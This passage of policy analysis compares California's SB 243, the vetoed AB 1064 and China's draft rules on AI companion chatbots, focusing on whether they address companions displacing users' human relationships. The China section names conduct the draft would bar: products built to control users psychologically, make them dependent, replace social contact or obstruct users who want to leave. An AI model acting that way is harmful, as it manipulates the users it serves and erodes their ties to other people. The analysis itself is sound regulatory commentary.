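The two American laws are aimed at acute harm. A company could comply fully with both while its customers gradually stopped ringing their friends. From July 2027 California will also collect annual figures from companies on how often they refer users to crisis services, but these won't show whether AI is displacing users' contact with other people. The law lets people sue if a violation injures them, but a company doesn't violate it when a user stops ringing their sister.

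An early version of California's SB 243 would also have restricted rewards designed to keep users engaged, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. The governor vetoed a separate bill, AB 1064, that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Restricting rewards would have come closer to addressing the displacement of human relationships, since some of the time people spend with a companion chatbot would otherwise be spent with other people.

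China's draft is the only one of the three that mentions displacement directly. It would bar companies from aiming to replace social interaction, control users psychologically or make them dependent, and from obstructing users who want to leave. The rule on replacing social interaction could still miss most of the problem, because a patient, well-informed product could replace many friends even if the company never aimed for that.

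A government that regulates AI companions also gains power over the people who love them. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) studies users who lost companions as China moved to national rules. Some providers offered better ways than others to preserve a companion, but users who switched providers were still subject to the same requirements. Americans who lost GPT-4o could at least subscribe to a competitor instead.
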